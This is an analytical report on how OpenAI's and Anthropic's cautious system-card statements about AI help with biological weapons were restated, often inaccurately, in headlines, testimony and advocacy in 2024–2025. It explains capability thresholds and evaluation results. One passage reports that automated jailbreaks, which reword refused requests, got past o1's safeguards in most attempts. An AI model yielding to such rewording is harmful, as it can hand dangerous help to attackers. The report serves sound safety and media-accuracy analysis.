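# How cautious AI safety reports on biological risk were retold in headlines and testimony

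## What developers' safety reports say about biological risk, and what can change in the retelling

OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, publish a safety report with each major model they release. Several of these reports in 2024 and 2025 discussed whether a model might help someone make a biological weapon. The companies worded them carefully, writing that a model could help experts with planning, that they could not rule out a risk, or that they were treating a model as highly capable as a precaution. Journalists, lawmakers and witnesses before legislatures often repeated these statements as the stronger claim that the model can help people build bioweapons.

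To judge such a retelling, readers need to know what the original report meant. These reports are more technical than they look because they use "high", "novice" and "cannot rule out" in specialized senses.

### System cards and the frameworks behind them

Developers call their safety reports system cards. In a system card, the developer describes how it tested the model, which risks it found and what safeguards it added. Outside specialists often run some of the tests, but the developer decides what to print. Biology is one topic among many. The abstract of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 also lists tests of computer use, coding, misaligned behaviour and the model's own welfare. The blogger Simon Willison (2025), in *System Card*, put the card's length at 120 pages, nearly three times that of the card for the previous model.

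Few people will read 120 pages, so short versions matter, and the developer writes the first ones. Anthropic condensed the whole card into a few summaries and one sentence on the outcome on its website. A restatement, meaning any later version of a developer's statement, can therefore come from the developer itself. The cards also change after release. Anthropic recorded corrections made in July and September 2025 in a later edition of the Claude 4 card, and its *Claude 4.1 System Card* is a supplement that refers readers to the May document for the methods.

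Each card relies on a second document, the developer's framework, which sets out in advance which abilities would be dangerous enough to call for stronger safeguards. Such a level of ability is called a capability threshold. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own that December. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counts 11 companies besides Anthropic that have adopted similar frameworks. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have also built on them. The card reports results and the framework defines the scale, so a sentence like "we classify this model as High" means little without the framework.

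Developers use judgement to assign a level based on test results, and no outside body makes the decision. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test scores and recommends a level, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (revised April 2025) describes this as "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

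Judgement is necessary because the threshold concerns people making weapons, while the tests mostly measure how well a model answers questions, for instance about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI acknowledges in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions about the bioweaponization pathways". It also treats its scores as a lower bound, since someone with better prompts or more time might get more out of the model than the testers did. Much of the hedging in the cards (wording that limits how strongly a claim is made) comes from these two weaknesses in the tests.

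### Medium, High and ASL-3

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) graded chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers together as Low, Medium, High or Critical. A model rated Low was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. A model rated Medium gave "meaningfully improved assistance" that made "existing experts" in the relevant advanced fields better able to create "a known CBRN threat". OpenAI said the risk at this level was limited because such experts already have the knowledge and a reputation to lose.

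Under OpenAI's 2023 thresholds, a model reached High if it enabled an expert to "develop a novel threat vector", or if it gave "anyone with basic training in a relevant field", such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, enough help to create a CBRN threat. Only the Critical definition covered people with no training. OpenAI called its thresholds from Medium upwards "speculative" and expected to refine them.

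OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which it said had played no operational part, and moved nuclear and radiological dangers to a separate list for further study. A model could no longer reach High by helping experts create novel threats. A model now had to give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices, defined as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", to create "known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI measures that assistance against the tools available in 2021. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so a model could in principle reach High while offering little more help than a rival chatbot already on the market.

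Anthropic, by contrast, uses ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) to mean a set of safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups. The capability threshold that triggers these safeguards is called CBRN-3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, which was in force when Claude Opus 4 appeared, defines CBRN-3 as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and also to deploy them. Its example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, which is much more training than one introductory course.

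| Level | Who gets help | To do what | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, OpenAI, December 2023 | Existing experts | Create a known CBRN threat | May release the model |
| High, OpenAI, December 2023 | Experts, or people with basic training | Experts: develop a novel threat. Basic training: create a CBRN threat | Hold back release until safeguards bring the risk down to Medium |
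| High, OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with a basic technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Hold back release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| CBRN-3, Anthropic, May 2025 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Create or obtain, and deploy, CBRN weapons | Apply the ASL-3 safeguards |

"Medium" in a 2024 article and "High" in a 2025 article come from two different scales, and neither level describes help to the general public. The definitions have since changed again. Anthropic lists five further versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between February and July 2026, and the first, version 3.0, sets out the thresholds in a new table. Someone who looks up the terms today may find a different text from the one behind the 2025 decisions.

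### Findings, classifications and forecasts

A finding in a system card describes what happened when testers used the model. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave a test version of the agent ten very hard biology questions that each required a thorough literature search. The agent answered four correctly, while the earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5. Some findings are broader. OpenAI's card for the model o1 (2024) reported that o1 could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat, and rated the model Medium.

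Many findings, including SecureBio's, come from tests of an unmitigated model, an unreleased version without the public product's safeguards. Companies test it to see what a determined attacker could extract. OpenAI's system cards call it "pre-mitigation" or "helpful-only". These tests show what the safeguards have to block, and separate tests measure how well they do so.

A developer makes a precautionary classification when it treats a model as if it had crossed a threshold, without having shown that it did. In the agent card, OpenAI announced that it would treat the launch as High, and added that "we do not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. Anthropic similarly put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 before settling whether the model needed it.

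Forecasts are about models that do not yet exist or that the company has not released. In a June 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach its High capability level in biology, and that current models such as o3 were below that level.

Findings, forecasts and classifications can be told apart by what would prove each of them wrong. A finding is wrong if other testers repeat the work and get a different result, and a forecast is wrong if the model does not appear within the predicted time. A classification can be hasty or wise, but a later study showing that the model lacked the ability would not make it false, because the developer never claimed that the model had it. A retelling that presents a classification as a finding therefore attributes to the developer a refutable claim that it did not make.

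### Safeguards unless the risk is ruled out

Testing often fails to show whether a model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's policy has a rule for this case. The company keeps its ordinary safeguards, ASL-2, only if it can demonstrate that the model is sufficiently far below the capability threshold. If it cannot, it will "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

Anthropic sets a demanding standard for ruling out the risk. It has to identify the likely ways of misuse, run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, show that skilled people with realistic resources cannot draw those skills out, and estimate how much better techniques might raise the scores before the next round of tests. It also leaves a margin in case someone steals or retrains the model. A model can therefore miss the standard because of things that have not happened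 and may never happen. In a footnote, Anthropic foresees "a substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still cannot rule the risk out to its satisfaction.

In a comment on the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee explained the idea with two lines. A model at the red line definitely has the dangerous ability. The yellow line is a lower test score, above which the company can no longer rule the ability out. Any model past the yellow line gets the stronger safeguards, so an outsider who sees only the safeguards cannot tell whether the model has also passed the red line.

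OpenAI's rule is looser. Its 2025 framework has the company start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, even before any formal determination. The framework's open-ended list of decisions for the Safety Advisory Group includes finding that the model has crossed the threshold, finding that it has not, and calling for more research. The list does not include treating the model as having crossed the threshold as a precaution, though OpenAI did this three months later.

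An invented example shows why a company would do so. Suppose Company A's staff put the chance that its model M could really help a novice make a known biological threat at 20%. If M has this ability, releasing it without safeguards causes a loss of 50 units. Safeguards cause a loss of 1 unit, in engineering time and in honest biologists turned away. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 50 = 10 without safeguards and 1 with safeguards that work perfectly. In general, such safeguards are worth having whenever p × L is greater than C, where p is the chance that the model has the ability, L is the loss from releasing a capable model without safeguards, and C is the loss from the safeguards themselves. Here that means whenever p exceeds 2%, or 4% if the safeguards prevent only half the harm.

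Company A therefore classifies M as High even though it thinks there is only a 20% chance that M has the ability. It would have done the same if it had put the chance at 5% or 95%. If ten companies were in Company A's position and a newspaper wrote that each one's model "can help novices make bioweapons", the newspaper would be wrong about eight of them on average, even though all ten had classified their models as High.

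The numbers are made up. The real frameworks use phrases instead, "holistic judgment" at OpenAI and "sufficiently below" at Anthropic. Readers outside the companies cannot tell whether a precautionary High classification means a 10% chance or a 70% chance.

Readers would also be wrong to treat a precautionary classification as an all-clear. A 20% chance of a harm this large is alarming, and a company that says "we cannot rule it out" is making a serious admission if it could rule out the risk for its earlier models. The tests may also be at fault. If they have become too easy to separate a dangerous model from a harmless one, a developer will be unable to rule out the risk however weak the model is. The classification therefore depends on both the model and the tests, and the label does not show how much each contributed.

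### Six questions for a retelling

Six questions pick up most of what can change between a developer's sentence and a later version of it.

1. How sure is the claim?
2. Who is helped?
3. With what, meaning which part of the work, and compared with which other tools?
4. Is the threat a known one or a new one?
5. Does the claim concern the model with its safeguards or without them?
6. Is it about a model that people can use now, or a later one?

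The third question includes what researchers call uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with other resources such as a web search. A model may give accurate answers and still provide little uplift if a search would have found the same material. The fourth question matters because the dangers differ in kind. In 2023, OpenAI worried about novel threats because defences such as vaccines are much weaker against them or do not exist.

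In an invented example, a system card includes the sentence "We cannot rule out that the successor to Model M, before we add safeguards, will help trained biologists plan the reproduction of a known biological threat." The headline about it is "AI firm admits its chatbot helps people make new bioweapons."

| Question | Invented card | Invented headline |
|---|---|---|
| How sure? | The developer cannot rule it out | The developer admits it |
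| Who is helped? | Trained biologists | People |
| With what? | Planning | Making |
| Known or new? | Known | New |
| With or without safeguards? | Without | The product as sold |
| Now or later? | The next model | Now |

The headline gets all six wrong. Real cases are seldom so bad, and the milder versions are harder to judge. Another invented headline reads, "Next AI model could help biologists plan a biological attack, firm says." It keeps the people and the date but drops the safeguards and the word "known". It also changes "plan the reproduction of a threat" to "plan an attack", which includes choosing a target and releasing the agent. The word "could" is ambiguous. The headline writer may have meant it as a fair substitute for "cannot rule out", but a reader in a hurry may well take "could help" to mean "would be able to help".

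Omitting an answer is a smaller fault than replacing it. No headline has room for all six answers, and an article may include what its headline leaves out. It is therefore useful to record whether each restatement kept, omitted or replaced each answer, and whether the headline and the article agree.

Even the developers describe novices inconsistently. To most people, "AI helps novices make weapons" suggests someone with no scientific training, but OpenAI's novice has a basic technical background and Anthropic's may have a degree. In its June 2025 post, OpenAI wrote of "people with minimal expertise" in the main text and of novices "with basic relevant training" in a footnote. A reporter could have quoted the main text accurately and still passed on the looser description.

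### Reading a definition as a finding

A news article can misstate a model's risk without anyone exaggerating. Suppose a company announces that it is treating a model as High. A reporter looks up the term, finds that a High model can help novices create known biological threats, and writes that the company has given its model a High rating, meaning that it can help novices create biological threats. The rating and the definition both have sources, but together they don't support the article's claim, because the company put the model in the category in case it met the definition.

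The inference would be sound if the company had classified the model because of a finding. When tests convince a developer that a model meets the definition, quoting the definition is close to quoting the result, though the tests may have covered only part of the definition, such as planning. The same explanatory clause can therefore be accurate about one system card and wrong about the next. Its writer has to know whether the classification rests on a finding, and that information appears in a different sentence from the definition, sometimes in a different document.

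Retellings can also misrepresent OpenAI's framework, which lists beside each threshold the harm that could follow if a model at that level were released without safeguards. For High, this is a significantly greater likelihood and frequency of biological or chemical terror attacks by non-state groups. For Critical, OpenAI mentions "millions of deaths". Someone who applies one of these descriptions to a particular model leaves out whether the model has the ability and whether its safeguards work.

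ASL-3 refers to a set of protections, but "an ASL-3 model" sounds like a description of the model, as "a category 3 hurricane" describes a storm. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that its policy lets it release a model under "a higher standard than we are sure is needed", and that it might remove the protections if further study showed that the model fell short of the threshold. The label therefore doesn't establish that a model has reached the threshold.

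A retelling can also understate the risk. A company spokesman or a sceptic can point to the word "precautionary" and conclude that the concern was baseless, although the tests behind the decision may have shown real gains.

### How the cases were chosen

The following cases run from September 2024 to August 2025 and cover OpenAI's o1, the forecasts about coming models, Claude Opus 4, and then ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. All are prominent. In each, the developer's own text is public and dated, and enough of the later retellings name or quote it for a reader to trace the wording from one to the next.

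These cases are not a random sample of press coverage, because statements that reached a hearing or a national headline had already attracted attention. A striking version probably spreads further than a dull, accurate one, and careful articles that kept every hedge may be common but leave fewer traces. The cases can show how a meaning changed, who changed it, and that a given error happened more than once. Estimating how often the press as a whole gets such statements wrong would take a systematic count of articles.

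## OpenAI's o1, September 2024: from the system card to the Senate

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first models in its o1 family. Both work through a problem in a long series of written steps before they answer, and they beat GPT-4o, the company's previous flagship, on many tests of science, mathematics and programming. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Low for CBRN threats, the category that includes biology, but it rated the new models Medium. At that level, a model gives experts real help with a known threat, and OpenAI may still release it.

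OpenAI summed up the biology results in three sentences in the system card it published that day. It wrote that the models "can help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat". It called this risk limited because such experts already know a great deal, but added that the ability might be an early sign of later developments. It said the models "do not enable non-experts to create biological threats", because making one takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace.

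That summary covers five of the six questions. The models can help, they can do so now, the people who benefit are experts, the help is with planning, and the threat is a known one. OpenAI did not specify there whether the finding applies to the models with or without their safeguards, so readers have to work that out from the tests. OpenAI updated the card's web page on December 5, 2024, but the September retellings were based on the earlier text.

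### The tests behind the Medium rating

All the tests OpenAI published in support of the rating were about biology. It explained that biological threats have the lowest barriers to entry among the catastrophic risks it considered.

Some of the tests asked for long written answers about five stages of making a biological threat. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that had worked with dangerous agents for national security, helped to design the questions and the marking scheme. Unmitigated versions of both models did well on four of the stages, often far better than GPT-4o, and poorly on the earliest, which concerns ideas. The unmitigated o1-preview marked the answers, including its own, and OpenAI checked the grades against the judgement of a biosecurity expert.

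OpenAI then had 44 biologists compare the models' answers with answers by experts. An evaluator saw one of each and picked the better one for accuracy, for clarity and for how easily someone could follow it in a laboratory. The biologists made 5,575 comparisons across several versions of the models. The figures below are the share of comparisons each model won, and 50% would mean it was as good as the experts.

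| Unmitigated model | More accurate | Easier to understand | Easier to carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.5% | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| o1-mini | 67.4% | 50.6% | 79.6% |
| o1-preview | 72.4% | 69.5% | 74.3% |

The human answers were strong because OpenAI took each one from the three best that experts with internet access had written for its GPT-4o tests. But the evaluators judged only written answers, and nobody carried out any of the procedures, so the last column records what biologists expected to be easier.

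The test closest to the summary's wording was also the smallest. Over a week, six biology experts answered the long questions while consulting the unmitigated o1-preview. All six said it was significantly useful beyond the internet and sped up their searches, but only two said it significantly helped them with information they would not have found online. The experts also complained of invented citations and mistakes in very long procedures. OpenAI had described the test as comparing experts with and without the model, but it published only the experts' opinions and no scores for either condition. The finding that o1 "can help experts" is therefore supported by good evidence that biologists rate the model's answers highly, but only weak evidence about how much better experts do with it.

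All of these results came from unmitigated models. OpenAI also collected comparisons for the versions released to customers, but left out their combined win rates because those versions consistently refused to answer at certain stages. The Safety Advisory Group rated the unmitigated models Medium and gave the released ones the same rating "to err on the side of caution".

OpenAI was the first to omit this distinction, in its own summary. Earlier in the card, OpenAI says that the names o1-preview and o1-mini refer to the released versions unless otherwise noted, and the summary contains no such note. Readers who follow that rule will take "can help experts" as a statement about the public product.

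It was a fairly harmless one, because the safeguards could often be bypassed. Outside testers used automated jailbreaks, which reword a refused request until the model answers it. The released o1-preview withstood them 44% of the time and o1-mini only 15%. But OpenAI reported that when specialists in international security tried to plan real-world attacks with the models, both either refused the most serious requests or answered too poorly to give an attacker an advantage. A determined expert might have got some of the help that the tests measured, but probably not all.

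### How "meaningfully" came to describe the risk

The Financial Times reported the story within a day. Slashdot, a technology discussion site, reposted the opening of the article as *OpenAI Acknowledges New Models Increase Risk of Misuse To Create Bioweapons* (2024). There, the newspaper wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged that its latest models had "meaningfully" increased the risk of people misusing AI to create biological weapons. It also reported that the Medium rating was the highest OpenAI had ever given. Further down, according to Benzinga's *ChatGPT Creator OpenAI Says Its Latest Models Pose Bioweapons Creation Risk*, the newspaper quoted the company as saying that the technology had "meaningfully improved" experts' ability to create bioweapons.

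The quoted word, "meaningfully", is OpenAI's, but it does not come from the card's findings about experts. In the chapter on biological threats, OpenAI used it once, to describe the margin by which the new models beat GPT-4o on a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures. OpenAI's 2023 framework also used "meaningfully improved" in its definition of Medium, to describe the assistance a model gives. The newspaper may have taken the word from there, or someone at the company may have supplied it. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, spoke to the reporters.

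It was reasonable for the newspaper to borrow from the definition, because OpenAI had based the rating on test results. But the article's opening drops the word "known" from the definition's reference to creating a known threat. More importantly, it uses the adverb to describe how much greater the risk is, while the framework uses it to describe how much better the help is. OpenAI had called that risk limited.

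A model that gives each person more help can add less risk overall, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a country has 1,000 people with the skills to make a known biological weapon, each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year, and 20% of attempts succeed. The chance of a successful attack is then about 1,000 × 0.000001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 a year, or 1 in 5,000. If a model raises these experts' success rate to 30%, the yearly risk goes up by 1 in 10,000. Now suppose another model gives a million people with basic training, who try just as rarely, a 1% chance of success where they had none. The added risk is 1,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year, or 1 in 100. That is a hundred times the risk the first model adds, even though the second model helps each person much less.

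This is the reasoning behind "risk is limited", and it depends on assumptions that could be wrong. If the few experts were much more likely to try than everyone else, for example because a terrorist group had recruited them, the gap would shrink. In the Financial Times's defense, OpenAI itself called its scale a scale of risk and had just moved its models up one step. Even so, a reader who saw only the opening would not have learned that the people concerned were experts or that OpenAI had two more levels above Medium.

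Other outlets worked from the newspaper's version. Slashdot's headline was milder because it dropped "meaningfully". Benzinga kept the reference to experts but wrote in its first sentence that o1 "could potentially be misused", which is weaker than the newspaper's wording. AiNews made a different error by attributing to the system card itself the claim that o1 "meaningfully improved" experts' ability to develop bioweapons. That quotation does not appear in the card's biology chapter.

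### "Can create bioweapons"

By September 16 the story had reached India, where Firstpost published *OpenAI's o1 model aka Strawberry can create bioweapons* (2024). (Strawberry was a nickname for o1.) Firstpost added in the rest of the headline that the "AI giant" accepted that the model came with a "medium risk." In this headline, the model makes the weapon without any person involved, and OpenAI agrees.

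The article under the headline is more careful. Its first paragraph describes an increased risk of misuse, and it then explains the rating as meaning that the models "enable experts to develop bioweapons more effectively". It omits the words "planning" and "known", and it never mentions that OpenAI had denied that the models enable non-experts. The headline probably shortened the newspaper's phrase about misuse "to create" weapons. In that phrase a person misuses the model and creates the weapon, but without the word "misuse" the model appears to create it.

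In a test a little closer to the headline, OpenAI gave the models access to a computer and set them three tasks that a laboratory assistant might do, such as ordering DNA from a supplier. The unmitigated versions of o1-preview and o1-mini failed every task in all ten attempts. Some of the released versions completed one task, and o1-mini with a web-browsing tool placed the DNA order every time. OpenAI concluded that models "cannot yet automate biological agentic tasks", meaning they could not yet do this kind of work without a person. These tasks are clerical and far short of making anything, so the card contradicts the headline fairly directly.

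The error in *But how risky are OpenAI's new models, really?*, from the American business and technology site Sherwood News, is easier to miss because accurate quotations surround it. The article quoted in full the card's sentence about experts and known threats. It then asked why OpenAI had released the models at all, and answered that, according to the company, they only help "really smart experts make novel biological threats", replacing the card's "known" with "novel". Directly afterwards it quoted the rest of OpenAI's summary, including the denial about non-experts.

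The paraphrase replaces "known" with "novel" and planning with making. The first change would have moved the models from Medium to High. The paraphrase therefore presents a finding that would have stopped o1's release as OpenAI's reason for releasing it. Nothing suggests that the writer meant to make the models sound worse, since the paragraph explains why the danger was smaller than it seemed. "Novel" may have sounded natural next to "biological threats".

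The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons* is short but accurate. In two sentences, the German technology site wrote that o1 can help experts with the operational planning of replicating known biological threats, that this is only a medium risk because such experts already know a lot, and that non-experts can't use the models to create such threats. The headline gives the classification and makes no claim about what the model can do. Like everyone else, The Decoder did not mention that the tests had used unmitigated models.

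Sherwood and The Decoder worked from the system card, and both kept the denial about non-experts. Benzinga, which credited the Financial Times, and Firstpost, which told much the same story with the same remarks by Murati, did not include it. Four articles are too few to prove anything about the press, but the pattern is what one would expect if writers can only repeat the caveats that appear in their sources.

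### William Saunders before the Senate

On September 17, five days after o1's release, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard testimony from AI company insiders about oversight of the industry. One witness, William Saunders, had worked on OpenAI's technical staff for three years and resigned because he no longer trusted the company to make responsible decisions on its own. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he called o1 "the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk", explaining in the same sentence that it could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat.

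Saunders was more faithful to the card than most of the journalists. He kept its limits, that the model could help experts, with planning, to reproduce a known threat. He added the hedge "steps towards", which matches OpenAI's remark that the ability might be an early sign of later developments. He left out that OpenAI called the risk limited, that it said the models didn't help non-experts create a threat, and that the testers had used models without safeguards.

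The phrase "first system" is broader than the card supports. OpenAI compared o1 with its own earlier models and had not rated models from Anthropic, Google or anyone else. The card would have supported "the first OpenAI system to reach Medium."

Saunders used the sentence to argue that without rigorous testing a developer could miss this kind of ability, that OpenAI had repeatedly put release ahead of rigour, and that the law should therefore require outside tests before and after release. Including the missing sentence about non-experts would not have undermined that argument. He did not claim that anyone could now make a weapon, which is the claim that would have given him a strong motive to leave the sentence out. Still, a senator with no other source would have heard "biological weapons risk" without hearing that the company considered the risk limited.

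The technology news site Decrypt then added "and new" to "known" in its report of the testimony. The written statement has only "known" in that sentence. In the sentence before it, Saunders warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as systems that could do most jobs people can do, could assist in creating "novel biological weapons". A reporter working quickly might have run the two sentences together, turning a warning about a future system into a finding about one already on sale. This was the same error as Sherwood's, and it too described o1 as if it had reached High.

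### Yoshua Bengio and California's SB 1047

OpenAI published the rating while California was deciding on Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for hazardous abilities and take steps against catastrophic harm. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and one of the best-known AI researchers, had already defended the bill in *Fortune* as a bare minimum for effective regulation (Bengio, 2024). His article appeared on August 15, four weeks before o1 came out, and noted that the bill relied on developers to assess their own risks.

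Bengio said of o1 that if OpenAI had indeed reached medium risk for these weapons, as it reported, then laws such as SB 1047 were all the more urgent. He attributed the rating to OpenAI, did not claim to know independently what the model could do, and made no statement about who could build which weapons. Benzinga and Firstpost left out the condition. Benzinga wrote that he had pointed out the urgency of such legislation, and Firstpost that he had highlighted the importance of urgent regulation "in light of these risks", as though he had confirmed them.

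The condition was true, because OpenAI had published the rating. Whether the conclusion follows depends on how a person interprets Medium. The argument will convince someone who takes it to mean "can help people make bioweapons", but anyone who has read the card will need a further reason, because OpenAI's own framework treated Medium as safe enough for release. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, acknowledged in its *AI Safety Newsletter #42* that a Medium rating did not trigger OpenAI's safety commitments, but argued that the move from Low to Medium meant that High might not be far off. This argument relies on the trend, so it would hold even if o1 itself were harmless.

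In the same newsletter, the Center said Medium meant that models could now "meaningfully uplift experts in creating CBRN threats". This is close to OpenAI's definition, but both are broader than what OpenAI had shown, since the published tests were about biology and the finding was about planning. The Center also left out OpenAI's denial about non-experts.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 at the end of September. In the passages the Center quoted from his letter, his objections did not depend on o1. He wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

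The table compares these versions with the card. "Omitted" means that the wording does not address the point, and Decrypt's addition is in the same row as the testimony Decrypt reported.

| Version | How sure? | Who is helped? | With what? | Known or new? | Safeguards? | Now or later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, card summary | "Can help" | Experts, and not non-experts | Planning | Known | Not stated; tests ran without them | Now |
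| Financial Times, opening | The company acknowledged it | Omitted | Creating weapons | Omitted | Omitted | Now |
| Firstpost, headline | The company accepts it | Nobody; the model acts | Creating weapons | Omitted | Omitted | Now |
| Sherwood News, paraphrase | Kept | Kept | Making threats | Novel | Omitted | Now |
| The Decoder | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Omitted | Now |
| Saunders | "Steps towards" risk | Experts; non-experts omitted | Kept | Kept; Decrypt added "and new" | Omitted | Now |
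| Bengio on o1 | "If" | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Now |

### Whether OpenAI had shown that novices get no help

This section has so far judged other accounts against the system card, but one of the card's three sentences is not reliable enough for that. OpenAI hedged its claim about experts but stated flatly that the models do not enable non-experts to create biological threats.

Luca Righetti, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, examined this denial in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post from the autumn of 2024. OpenAI was developing hands-on laboratory tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory but released o1-preview before they were ready. It instead used three multiple-choice tests as early indicators of laboratory skill. Righetti wrote in a personal capacity and disclosed that his employer had funded two of the three tests.

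According to Righetti, a test like this can support the denial only if it is clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory and the model clearly fails it, since a model that fails the easier task presumably can't do the harder one. He then looked for the scores of human experts, but OpenAI had not published most of them.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview, unmitigated | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
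| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory procedures) | 57.4% | 74.5% | About 79%, with Google |
| Gryphon's questions on unwritten know-how | 66.7% | 69.1% | Not published |
| Cloning Scenarios (working out the results of DNA experiments) | 39.4% | 39.4% | 60%, with specialised software |

ProtocolQA is the easiest of the three, and o1-preview did not fail it. The 74.5% comes from a version that was still in training, and OpenAI mentioned in the text that the final released version scored 81%. That is about level with experts who could search the web. On Gryphon's questions nobody outside can tell whether 69.1% is good or bad, because OpenAI published neither an expert score nor any sample questions. Righetti pointed out that even well-known tests contain many faulty questions, so 69% might already be as well as an expert would do. (OpenAI described the new models as "non-trivially outperforming"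 GPT-4o here, a gain of about two or three points.)

The model fell well short of the experts only on Cloning Scenarios. That test is meant to show whether a model can assist professional biologists with new research, and experts need specialised software and up to an hour for a single question. Some biological and chemical threats do not involve this kind of work, so a model could do badly on the test and still be a useful coach for a beginner. The test also has only 33 questions, so each is worth about three percentage points. A score of 39.4% is 13 right answers, and the released o1-preview's 36.4% is 12.

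Righetti worried more broadly that a model's score when it works alone may be a poor guide to what a person can do with it. He cited OpenAI's August 2024 tests of GPT-4o, in which novices answering long biology questions scored 20 to 30% with the internet and 50 to 70% with the model's help. In the September card, GPT-4o on its own scored close to zero on what seem to be similar questions, although OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking in between. If the August result holds, it also counts against Saunders's "first system" claim, because OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Low.

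Righetti also reported evidence that didn't support his argument. A pilot study by the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview and other models access to tools that included DNA software, and found "no clear effect" on their cloning scores. On BioLP-bench, another test of finding errors in procedures, o1-preview's score of 36% looks alarming next to the experts' score of about 38%, but the test's creator commented under the post that his experts had been graduate students. He added that models with similar scores on ProtocolQA could differ by a factor of two on BioLP-bench, and that no one knew why. Tests that disagree this much are poor evidence for any firm claim, whether that novices won't be tempted or that they are dangerous.

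The criticism also does not show that OpenAI's denial was false. The company argued that laboratory skills come from practice, and many biologists would agree. The system card contains some evidence for this. Outside scientists who tried the models on ordinary scientific tasks found that o1-preview left out warnings about explosive hazards and suggested unsuitable containers for chemicals, and they judged that it should not be relied on where physical safety is at stake. A beginner who followed such advice could easily fail or get hurt.

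Whether the denial holds depends largely on how much of a laboratory worker's skill can be put into words. If most of it can, a model that answers every question could replace much of the training. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by the RAND research institute, takes this view. It warns that safety assessments that rely on unwritten skill as a barrier may create a false sense of security, and cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to build an explosive. One case from chemistry doesn't settle the matter for biology, but it shows that claims about what amateurs can't do need testing.

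In September 2024 OpenAI's laboratory study was still under way. OpenAI could have said so and written that it had no evidence that the models enable non-experts. Instead it wrote "do not enable". The Decoder and Sherwood News repeated this accurately, which gave their careful readers more reassurance than the tests could support. Saunders and Firstpost left out the denial, and so happened not to pass on an unproven claim.

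OpenAI also stood to gain from the firm version, because a finding that o1-preview meaningfully helped people with basic training would have meant rating the model High and delaying its release. Righetti credited OpenAI's staff with publishing enough detail for outsiders to check their work. After checking it himself, he could not tell whether o1-preview met the definition of High, and he doubted that OpenAI could either.

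## Forecasts about the next model, February to June 2025

In September 2024 OpenAI stated flatly that o1 did not enable non-experts to create biological threats. Less than six months later it warned that its models were close to giving novices real help, and Anthropic published a similar warning the same week. Both warnings were about unreleased models, so people retelling them could now misstate the timing as well as the claim.

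### "On the cusp"

Deep research is a ChatGPT tool that searches the web in many steps and writes a report on what it finds. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), dated February 25, rated the tool Medium because it could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat. OpenAI had written the same about o1, but it now added that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". It expected them to gain this ability "in the near future", which would raise their rating to High.

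OpenAI said who would benefit and limited the claim to known threats, but it gave no date or probability and did not say whether it meant the models with or without safeguards. The tests suggest it meant without. On long questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the version without safeguards scored above 20% in every category, while the released version refused and scored zero on all the physical steps.

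Righetti had complained that the o1 card contained few expert scores. This time OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates answer 108 questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures. The median scientist scored 42%, and deep research's best score was 28%. On 350 virology questions, the unmitigated version of the model scored 62%, against a human average of 40%. The format may explain part of the difference, because the virology questions were multiple choice and the procedure questions gave no answers to choose from. A beginner whose experiment has failed has no list of answers either, so the procedure score may be the better guide to how much the model would help a novice.

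OpenAI (2025) repeated the warning almost word for word on April 16, in the system card for o3 and o4-mini. The evidence had become a little stronger, since an unmitigated o3 with web access at least matched the median scientist on the procedure questions, though it stayed below the scientists' consensus score of 54%. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below High. On the same page, OpenAI reported that o3 could help experts, described this risk as limited, and forecast that novices would be next, so a reporter could have given three different impressions by accurately quoting a different one of these statements each time.

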